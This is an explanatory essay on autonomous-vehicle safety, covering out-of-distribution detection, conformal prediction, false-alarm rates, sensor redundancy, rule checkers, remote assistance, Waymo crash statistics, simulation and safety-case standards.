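Strange objects on the road may be easier to detect if the training includes artificial examples of them. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) show an armchair on a road that an ordinary lidar network labels as road surface. They raised patches of road in recorded scans into random smooth bumps, trained a network to flag these as unfamiliar, and tested it on a benchmark of real obstacles such as chairs, buckets and surfboards. When set to flag 95% of the lidar points on the obstacles, the network also wrongly flagged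 3.3% of ordinary points, compared with 58% for an ensemble. But when the benchmark counted whole objects, which also requires a roughly correct outline, the network found only about a quarter of them.

The choice of detector can also affect how many unfamiliar objects pass as known. *ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) compares the features of each detected object with those of sentences such as "This object is a pedestrian", and treats an object that resembles none of the sentences as unfamiliar. When the threshold was set so that 95% of known objects passed as known, 37% of unfamiliar objects also passed with one version of the detector and 39% with another. An older method let through 37% with the first version but 67% with the second.

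A monitor can also draw on knowledge that the detector lacks. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that compares a detector's features with those of DINO, a large general vision network, and rejects an image if the two differ too much. The tests used everyday photographs, not driving data. The detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. With the same threshold, it found 71.4% of the people in accepted images of rain, snow and fog, and an average of 34.2% across six unusual kinds of image, including cartoons and paintings. A high detection rate on accepted images overstates the benefit to a car, because the car still has to drive through the scenes in the images it rejects.

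### Prediction regions with a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to construct a region that contains the true answer with a chosen probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as needing no assumptions about the model and minimal assumptions about the data.

Suppose a network predicts where pedestrians will be in two seconds. Engineers record $n$ encounters that played no part in training and measure the distance $s_i$ between the predicted and the actual position in each. If they can accept a miss in a share $\alpha$ of cases, they sort the errors and take

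$$q = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{-th smallest of } s_1, \dots, s_n.$$

The region $C$ for a new pedestrian is the circle of radius $q$ around the predicted position. The true position $Y$ then satisfies

$$P(Y \in C) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

With 999 recorded errors and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 900th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 m, the planner keeps the car out of a circle of radius 1.2 m around each predicted position, and the circle contains the pedestrian at least 90% of the time.

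The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every order of the 999 old errors and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. The 90% chance also holds for an inaccurate network, but its circles will be larger.

The guarantee has limits even if the assumption holds. To bring the probability of a miss down to one in a million, the rule needs at least 999,999 recorded errors. The guarantee is also an average over all situations. For example, overall coverage would be 90% if it were 93% in the 90% of encounters where people walk straight on and 63% in the 10% where they turn. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) refers to proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without further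 assumptions about the data.

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Using nuScenes data, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) set the size of the prediction regions using vehicles that drove straight on and tested them on turning ones. The regions covered only 66.9% of the turning vehicles instead of 90%. A version that allows for the shift raised coverage to 90.5%. Moving from Boston to Singapore made almost no difference, because the predictor assumed constant speed and heading, and its errors depend on how vehicles move. In both cities its error exceeded about 24 m in a tenth of cases, so regions with 90% coverage would be too large to drive around.

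Shift can also make the regions too large. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated regions on road users moving slower than 5 m/s and found that the regions covered 99.8% of the faster ones, again with a target of 90%. This is safer than covering too few, but a planner that avoids such regions will brake more than it needs to.

Engineers can enlarge the regions in advance. The method in *When Environments Shift* (2026) keeps its guarantee if the shift stays below a stated size, but engineers must choose that size before the car meets the new conditions. The car's own behaviour can also cause a shift. If a new controller leaves more room for pedestrians, more of them may step out in front of the car, and the recorded encounters no longer match the new ones. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) therefore recalibrates the regions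 with data collected under the new controller, and repeats this until they stop changing.

### What a detector cannot learn

Better detectors will still miss some unfamiliar inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no method trained only on familiar data can get arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every kind of unfamiliar input, however much training data it has.

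One difficulty is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. Suppose 10% of ordinary night images contain an indistinct dark patch, and so do half of the images with a strange obstacle. If a share $\alpha$ of all images contains a strange obstacle, ignoring the patches causes errors in $0.5\,\alpha$ of images, while flagging them causes errors in $0.1\,(1-\alpha)$. Flagging therefore causes fewer errors only if $\alpha$ is above one in six. Developers can't learn $\alpha$, or how often strange obstacles look like dark patches, from ordinary images, so collecting more of them doesn't help developers choose between flagging and ignoring.

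Fang and colleagues also proved that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they never look the same as familiar ones. This result applies, roughly, to models of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many different inputs as familiar. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the results to detectors that only have to rank inputs by how unfamiliar they are.

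These theorems rule out a guarantee of detecting every unfamiliar input, and Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm". The theorems still allow useful detection of some unfamiliar inputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input lies at least a fixed distance from all familiar ones, but that a lack of overlap is not enough by itself. An armchair on the road may be far from anything in the training data, but a worker holding a portable stop sign looks much like a pedestrian beside an ordinary one.

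### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if the events it looks for are rare. Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, and a monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar scenes and 1% of ordinary ones. In a million scenes, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary ones. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx \frac{1}{106}.$$

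Even if the monitor caught all 100 unfamiliar scenes, only 1 in 101 alarms would be right. For half of the alarms to be right, the monitor could flag at most about 1 in 10,500 ordinary scenes.

Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor has an easier task in this respect, because the detector missed something in 15% of the scans. But its false-alarm rate is 75.9%, so it would flag 79% of all scans, and only 18% of its alarms would be correct.

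How the car should respond to an alarm depends on these odds. Suppose driving on through an unfamiliar scene leads to a crash 10% of the time. If an alarm is right once in 106 times, ignoring it leads to a crash about 0.09% of the time. If a hard stop on a motorway causes a crash in 0.5% of cases, stopping at every alarm is about five times as dangerous as ignoring them. Slowing down gently is much less risky than a hard stop, so it may be worthwhile even if nearly all alarms are false.

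False alarms also tire the people who have to respond to them, which Zimmermann and colleagues call alarm fatigue. Their monitor is meant to reduce this by ignoring images that are unfamiliar but harmless and flagging only those in which the detector has probably missed a person.

A monitor can also wait for more evidence before it raises an alarm. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats monitoring as a trade between false alarms and delay. A standard method called CUSUM keeps a running score

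$$S_t = \max\!\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right),$$

where $e_t$ is the latest prediction error, $f$ its usual distribution and $g$ its distribution in the new conditions. Errors that are more likely under $g$ raise the score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $h$. The average time between false alarms is at least $e^h$ steps. If the score grows by 0.5 per step in the new conditions, the delay is about $2h$ steps.

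| Average time between false alarms | Threshold $h$ | Delay | Distance at 20 m/s and ten steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 6.9 | 14 steps | 28 m |
| 1,000,000 steps | 13.8 | 28 steps | 55 m |

The method assumes that engineers know $g$, which is unrealistic for conditions that nobody has foreseen. In tests with trajectory predictors, *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports an average detection delay of 8.2 steps when the new conditions were known and 12.4 when they were unknown, with about the same false-alarm rate. A monitor of this type also can't measure a prediction's error until it has observed where the other vehicle went.

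Measurements of false alarms in ordinary driving are still very limited. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) tested a monitor designed to predict when road users' intentions will diverge. The improved version raised two false alarms in 5.86 minutes of calm driving, or about one every three minutes. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be between one every 24 minutes and more than one a minute.

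### Adding different sensors

Another way to contain errors is to add a second kind of sensor that does not make the same ones. Cameras measure light and colour, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. Glare that blinds a camera does not affect radar, and a painted picture of a person may fool a camera, but lidar measures it as flat. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists additional sensors among the measures for addressing functional insufficiencies.

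Engineers then have to decide what the car does when its sensors disagree. Suppose two sensors make independent errors, and each misses 1% of obstacles and reports a false obstacle in 1% of empty scenes. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 0.01% of obstacles but brakes in about 2% of empty scenes. If it brakes only when both agree, it brakes in 0.01% of empty scenes but misses about 2% of obstacles. A second sensor therefore reduces one kind of error but increases the other, unless the software can tell which sensor to trust in the current conditions.

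Using different sensors also doesn't help if the error occurs after sensing, as it did in Tempe, where the software discarded positions that the sensors had measured.

### Checking the planner against rules

A learned planner can propose a trajectory while a simpler program checks whether the car may follow it. This checker compares the trajectory with the positions of other objects, the edge of the road and a list of rules. If the trajectory breaks a rule, the checker replaces it with a safe one, such as braking in the lane. Because the checker is short and contains no learned parts, engineers can analyse and test it like conventional brake software. They can then guarantee that it blocks every trajectory that breaks a rule, provided that its inputs are correct.

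Those inputs usually come from the same perception networks that the planner uses. The incidents on public roads show how much this matters.

| Incident | What perception provided | Whether a checker could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road in San Antonio | Water that might be too deep | Yes, with a rule against entering such water |
| Closed ramp in Phoenix | No recognised closure signs | No |
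| Pedestrian in Tempe | Her position, but not her past movement | Only if the checker had tracked her itself |
| Police officer hidden by traffic | An intersection that looked clear | Only if the checker had stored the order to stop |

The best-known formal rules for a checker are those of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the supplier Mobileye published in 2017. RSS defines safe distances in front of and beside the car, and has rules for right of way and for places with limited visibility. The smallest safe distance behind another car is

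$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B},$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ that of the front car. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at $B$, the hardest braking that the rule allows for. The rear car accelerates at $a$ during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b$. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$ m/s², $b = 5$ m/s² and $B = 8$ m/s², the distance is

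$$10 + 0.25 + 44.1 - 25 \approx 29 \text{ m}.$$

There would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules and the assumed limits held. If only the automated car follows the rules, others can still hit it, but it should not cause a crash.

Like the braking guarantee for the stationary obstacle, this guarantee depends on accurate inputs. If the front car is travelling at 15 m/s but perception reports 20 m/s, the safe distance is 40 m instead of 29 m. If the road allows the rear car to brake at only 3 m/s², the safe distance is 59 m. If perception misses the front car, the checker has no distance to compare with the rule.

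Engineers can reduce this dependence by giving the checker its own sensor and its own simple software, such as a lidar that detects any solid object without classifying it. Volvo's emergency braking could have played a similar role in Tempe, but Uber had switched it off. A checker that doesn't classify objects still can't enforce rules about school buses or police officers.

### Do separate channels fail separately?

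The case for a second channel, as with the two brake circuits, often rests on multiplying failure rates. If a camera system and a lidar system each miss one obstacle in 10,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in 100 million. Mobileye has used this argument for developing a camera system and a radar-lidar system separately, since each then needs far less test driving than a combined system would.

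Bad weather alone can spoil the calculation. Suppose heavy spray makes up 1% of driving, and each system misses 0.5% of obstacles in spray and about 0.005% otherwise. Each still misses about one in 10,000 overall. But even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, both systems miss an obstacle together in

$$0.01 \times 0.005^2 + 0.99 \times 0.00005^2 \approx 0.00000025$$

of cases, or once in 4 million. This is 25 times as often as simple multiplication suggests, and nearly all of these double misses happen in spray.

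Experiments have found that supposedly independent programs also fail on the same inputs. In 1986 Knight and Leveson published a test of 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from the same specification. In a million test cases, more than one program failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as independence would predict. Some cases were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

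The results for ensembles suggest that neural networks also have this problem. An ensemble raises an alarm only if its networks disagree, and the one Li and colleagues tested had to mark 58% of ordinary points to catch 95% of the points on strange obstacles. Its networks must often have agreed about the obstacles about as much as they did about ordinary road. They had all trained on the same data, so this is weaker evidence about a camera network and a lidar network. But those two often share training drives and labels too, and neither network will have trained on a type of object missing from the shared drives.

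Developers can measure how often channels fail together, but this takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the lidar system misses fewer than 1% of the obstacles that the camera system misses, they need about 300 camera misses with no lidar miss among them. If the camera system misses one obstacle in 10,000, the cars must meet about 3 million obstacles to produce that many misses. The result holds only for the conditions in which the cars met those obstacles.

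### When stopping is the hazard

Once a monitor or checker has found a problem, the car needs a fallback, such as stopping in its lane, pulling over or driving on slowly to a better place. A train on a fenced line can usually stop safely because the signals keep other trains away. A car that stops on a motorway relies on the drivers behind it to notice. Pulling over gets it out of their way, but it must correctly detect the kerb, cyclists and anyone near its wheels, as shown by the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

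A stopped car can also endanger people who are nowhere near it. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases in which driverless taxis interfered with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74, according to Koopman and Widen. No one established that any of these cases harmed a person, but they delayed and distracted crews. Eleven of the 74 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with one of the highest rates of emergency calls in the country. Not all such incidents involved stopped cars. Some cars drove into emergency scenes, and one reportedly dragged downed power lines and barrier tape along the street.

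A fallback that is reasonable for each car may still cause trouble when many cars use it at once. After an earlier mass stranding, Koopman and Widen asked what would happen if a disaster cut the power to traffic signals. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many signals went dark. IBTimes UK reports that driverless taxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock. Waymo suspended its service in the city until the next day.

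Waymo says its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation before crossing. The outage caused a surge in these requests, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. The weakness was this precaution, which works for one dark signal but fails for hundreds. Nothing in Waymo's account points to a perception error.

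### Help from a distance

A remote agent looks at a car's camera images and answers a question or suggests a path, but the car still drives itself. This works well when a car has stopped behind a double-parked van and cannot determine whether to go round it, but it is too slow for emergencies. If an answer takes five seconds, a car moving at 20 m/s covers 100 m in that time, so in practice the car has to slow down or stop before the answer arrives.

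Remote assistance also depends on the software detecting that it needs help. A car that confidently mistakes a closed ramp for an open one sends no request. Remote agents can make mistakes too, as one did in misjudging the school bus in Austin. They see only what the cameras transmit, and a damaged or overloaded phone network can cut the connection just when many cars need it.

The number of agents sets another limit. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars and 20 agents, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. The agents can answer 2,400 requests an hour. If each car sends one request an hour, answers come almost at once. Now suppose that during a power cut each car needs an answer after every six minutes of driving. The agents are busy all the time and get round to each car once every

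$$\frac{1{,}000}{2{,}400} \text{ hours} = 25 \text{ minutes}.$$

Each car therefore drives for six minutes and then waits for about 19. At any moment, about 760 of the 1,000 cars are stopped in the road.

After the outage, Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power failures so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. In the example, the agents could keep up if each car sent only two requests an hour. The cars would then cross most dark junctions without a human check, relying on their own perception to predict who else is about to go.

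## How can anyone show that the remaining risk is acceptable?

Monitors, rule checkers and remote agents will miss some errors, so a developer has to estimate how much harm its cars will still do and argue that this is tolerable. The most direct evidence is their crash record, and its strength depends on how rare crashes are and how far the cars have driven.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet causes deaths at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The probability that it drives $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The clean record rules out a rate with 95% confidence if a fleet with that rate would stay clean less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that it does not rule out satisfies

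$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to automated cars in a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet has to drive

$$\frac{3}{1.09 / 100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

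without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years. In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It adds about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). In late October Alphabet's chief executive put the total above 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), so the largest fleet has now driven the distance that seemed out of reach in 2016.

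But 275 million miles is enough only if there are no deaths, and each death increases the distance required. Waymo's miles include a fatal crash in January 2025, when a speeding car ran into stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car, and one person died. The Waymo car was not at fault, but the crash still counts because the American death rate also includes crashes that a driver could not have prevented.

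| Deaths | Highest rate not ruled out after 271.3 million miles | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 per 100 million | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.7 per 100 million | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.3 per 100 million | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.9 per 100 million | 711 million |

The national rate is also a poor benchmark for a city taxi, because it includes motorways and country roads and counts deaths rather than cars involved in fatal crashes. On ordinary roads in the areas where Waymo operated, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles between 2021 and 2024. One fatal crash in 271.3 million miles would show that Waymo does better than that, but three would be too many to show this. Waymo does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category and considers its mileage too small for a reliable comparison.

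Measuring the death rate takes much longer than bounding it. With $k$ observed deaths, the 95% margin of error is roughly $1.96/\sqrt{k}$ of the estimate, so a 20% margin requires about 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, observing that many would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving.

The website Driverless Future called conclusions like Kalra and Paddock's untenable as stated, citing mistakes in the statistical argument. The calculation counts deaths and ignores everything else that engineers know about the car. Some safety engineers instead see the result as evidence of what testing cannot show. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, places it beside older work on the same subject by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini. Engineers demand a failure rate of one in a billion hours for critical aircraft systems,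 and the 3/n rule requires 3 billion hours of testing to show that rate, or about 340,000 years.

### Crash rates against human drivers

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so their rates become clear much sooner. Waymo compares its crashes, taken from the reports that NHTSA's Standing General Order has required since 2021, with police records from the same cities. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made their own comparison for 2021 to 2024 from the same federal reports.

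| Analysis | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Crash serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
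| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |

The intervals for Waymo's own figures are rough calculations from the crash counts and treat the human rates as exact, but chance cannot explain reductions of this size in injuries and airbag deployments. The figure for serious injuries is based on only three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and lists a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time, so the count could rise, but it would have to rise more than tenfold to reach the human level.

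The IIHS study covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the study's 50 million miles, while human drivers would average about 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet with the human rate would have had none about a third of the time.

The two analyses handle unreported crashes differently. Waymo has to report minor scrapes that most people would never mention to the police, so its own comparison concentrates on more serious outcomes. It also raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injuries would be about 74%. Teoh and colleagues read the description of every incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They excluded about 78% of the incidents and kept the doubtful ones. Their judgements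 were subjective, but in the federal data the police were involved in 68% of the crashes rated reportable and 16% of the others.

The choice of which human drivers to compare against matters most in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and dense districts have more crashes. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, because official mileage data exist for it. As a result, Waymo finds 90% fewer injury crashes, and Teoh and colleagues find about 76% fewer. For all reportable crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues find a reduction of only 35%, and because this rests on 25 Waymo crashes, the true figure could plausibly be from 4% to 58%. Waymo's weighting corrects a mismatch in where the two groups drive, but it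 also makes the result depend on a model of where crashes happen.

Insurance claims can be used to check safety without police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo. The analysis found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

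The reductions vary by type of crash. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. In front-to-rear crashes, it counts 88 against 169. In most of the reportable front-to-rear crashes in the IIHS study, another driver hit the Waymo car from behind. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar pattern without mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA. In serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally frequent by definition. Jang sorted the crashes by type with a language model that was right about 74% of the time, but the rear-end result comes from the coded fields of the federal reports.

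### Objections to the comparison

Waymo supplies its own mileage and writes its own crash descriptions. Crash reporting is compulsory, NHTSA can act against a company that leaves crashes out, and Waymo publishes each crash's identification number so that others can repeat the calculation. The mileage is voluntary and harder to check, but Waymo would have to have overstated it more than fivefold to erase the reduction in injury crashes. The descriptions are a weaker point. Jang found that in 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment, the description neither mentioned the deployment nor gave any other sign that the crash was reportable. Anyone who judges severity from the text alone will therefore miss some serious crashes. Teoh and colleagues avoided this error by also using the coded airbag field.

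Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. In Jang's data, someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and in 66% of those involving human drivers. Among driverless cars with someone on board, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. If all the cars in the IIHS study had carried passengers and injuries had risen in the same proportion, injury crashes would have fallen by about 71% instead of 81%. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Airbag deployments fell just as much, which is good evidence that empty cars are not the main reason for the reduction in injury crashes.

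The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider it a legitimate benchmark because it describes how people really drive, but they caution that beating it does not make a car "safe". A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

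Koopman warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that some comparisons set automated driving in easy conditions against a human average that includes difficult ones. Waymo limits this problem by comparing driving in the same cities and leaving out freeways, but it can't adjust for time of day or weather because it has no human mileage broken down by either. Koopman also argues that average rates hide concentrations of risk, such as a fleet that drives negligently in one kind of situation. Suppose a fault around school buses injured one child every 50 million miles. Waymo's injury rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, a change too small to notice in the total, so the average could still be excellent even though the fault needed a recall.

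All of these results concern one company, Waymo. Teoh and colleagues had to restrict their rates to Waymo because its competitors publish little or no mileage. In Jang's comparison, Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes even under the broader definition of driverless. Without Waymo, the rear-end result is similar, but the interval runs from zero to 0.45.

### Old miles and new software

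A crash record reflects the software that was running at the time and the roads it ran on. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions to get enough data, and argues that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown so fast. Pooling measures the service's effect to date, but it can hide a bad release. The update behind the school-bus recall changed the cars' behaviour within weeks, when the record already included well over 100 million older miles.

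At 50 million miles a quarter, a new software version builds up its own record fairly quickly. If it runs for three months without a serious injury, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.06 serious-injury crashes per million miles, about 70% below the human benchmark of 0.21. For fatal crashes, the upper limit is 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Even the favourable result comes too late to help decide whether to release the software, because the public has already shared the road with it for three months.

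If a new software version changes only how the car parks, the old version's driving record is still good evidence of how the car handles junctions. With conventional code, engineers can trace which modules a change affects. But retraining a network can alter its output on any image, including those the old version handled correctly, so engineers have to repeat the tests before they can rely on the miles driven by the old version.

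New roads weaken the record in a different way, because they change how often each situation occurs. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are all on surface streets. On freeways, vehicles have less time to react to a closed lane, and construction workers stand close to fast traffic. The record from city streets was of little use in predicting the incidents that led California to bar Waymo from its freeways in November 2026. Waymo has continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026).

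A new city is a smaller change than a new road type, but its first results are too uncertain to be of much use. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers. That estimate was based on two crashes in about half a million miles, so the true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The benefit carried over to Austin, which is encouraging for similar cities. But none of the cities in the data gets appreciable snow, so the data can't show how safe the cars would be in a Minneapolis winter.

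### Testing rare events on purpose

Simulation lets engineers test a new version before release, and repeat a situation that occurs once in a million miles as often as they like. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the car would prevent many of the crashes that people cause. But engineers can't use them to find crashes that the car would cause and people would not, because the set includes only crashes that people failed to avoid.

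To estimate a crash rate from simulation, engineers also have to account for how often each situation occurs. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close in 1 of every 100,000 lane changes, and the automated car hits it in 10% of those cases. That makes the crash probability one in a million per lane change. If the simulator generates dangerous cut-ins only as often as they occur on the road, it needs about 100 million simulated lane changes to produce 100 crashes.

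Accelerated testing makes the dangerous case more frequent and corrects for this afterwards. Let $p(x)$ be the real probability of situation $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. Each crash then counts with the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

If half of the simulated lane changes are dangerously close, 2,000 runs produce about 100 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimate is

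$$\frac{100 \times 0.00002}{2{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

The answer is the same as before, with 50,000 times fewer runs.

The correction is exact only if $p$ is accurate. If close cut-ins are really three times as common as the engineers believe, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, and more runs will not reveal the error. The method also depends on the engineers knowing which situations are dangerous. Suppose the car has a second weakness that causes a crash in one of every million *ordinary* lane changes. This doubles the real risk, but the 1,000 ordinary runs in the test have only about a 0.1% chance of showing it. The estimate would still be one in a million, with a misleadingly small margin of error.

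The simulator must also reproduce what causes the car's errors. Engineers can model braking and tyres well, but it is much harder to render glare, spray or an unusual costume so that a network makes the same mistakes on the artificial image as on a real one. Some developers therefore feed recorded sensor data to the perception software and use simulation mainly for planning, although recordings cannot respond to what the car does. The test also omits situations that nobody thought to simulate, which matters a great deal if rare events together make up much of the risk.

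### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Waymo uses one to decide whether a version is ready for release. The aim is to show that there is no unreasonable risk, and Waymo later checks that decision against its crash statistics.

For a driverless taxi on city streets, part of the argument might be that the car will stop for pedestrians who step into its path. This claim rests on several others:

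- The car can stop within 40 m from its highest permitted speed.
- The brakes still work after any single fault.
- The perception network detects pedestrians at 40 m or more in all but one in a million encounters.
- The encounters in the test data resemble those on the streets where the taxi will drive.
- The company will notice if any of this stops being true.

Engineers can support the claims about stopping distance and brakes with calculations, fault trees and track tests, as they have done for decades. No derivation supports the claim about the network, so it depends on sampling. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million takes 3 million encounters without a miss, and successive images of the same person count as one encounter. Developers will usually have to settle for a weaker claim about the network and reduce the risk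 in other ways, for example by adding a lidar or lowering the speed. If they add a lidar, they also have to show that it rarely misses the same pedestrians as the network.

A learned component is built from training examples rather than a detailed specification, so developers cannot make its safety case by tracing each requirement through the code to a test. They have to show instead that the examples are sufficiently relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, that training has produced a suitable model, and that tests on separate data support the result. People can dispute each of these judgements.

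Safety engineers call doubt about the safety argument itself "assurance uncertainty". Suppose a test shows with 95% confidence that the network meets its target, provided that the test data are representative, and the engineers are 90% sure that they are. If the test provides no evidence when the data are unrepresentative, it supports the claim with only about 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 86% confidence. A test ten times as large could bring this close to 90%, but to get higher than that, the engineers would have to check the data against real streets.

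A small chance of a serious mistake can also dominate the risk. Imagine a new version that should crash a fifth as often as human drivers if its safety case is sound. There is a 2% chance that the argument contains a flaw, in which case the version would crash ten times as often as they do. The expected rate is

$$0.98 \times 0.2 + 0.02 \times 10 \approx 0.40$$

of the human rate. Half of that comes from the possible flaw. Halving the crash rate of the sound version would bring the total down to about 0.30, and so would halving the chance of the flaw. A small initial release is a cheap protection against the flaw, because a fleet that crashes ten times as often as human drivers will show it within a few million miles.

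### What the standards require

The main standards prescribe how developers should work and what they have to argue, but none specifies a crash rate that a car must achieve.

| Standard | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Criteria for acceptable risk, a search for unknown hazardous scenarios, validation against targets, monitoring after release | How low the risk must be, and when the search has gone far enough |
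| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for the AI component, control of the data throughout its life, an argument that the component is safe enough, monitoring in use | Which measurements and thresholds are sufficient, and how to derive them from the behaviour of the whole car |
| UL 4600 | A safety case that addresses a long list of topics, independent assessment, indicators that track whether its claims hold in service | The acceptable level of risk, the design of the car and the methods of testing |

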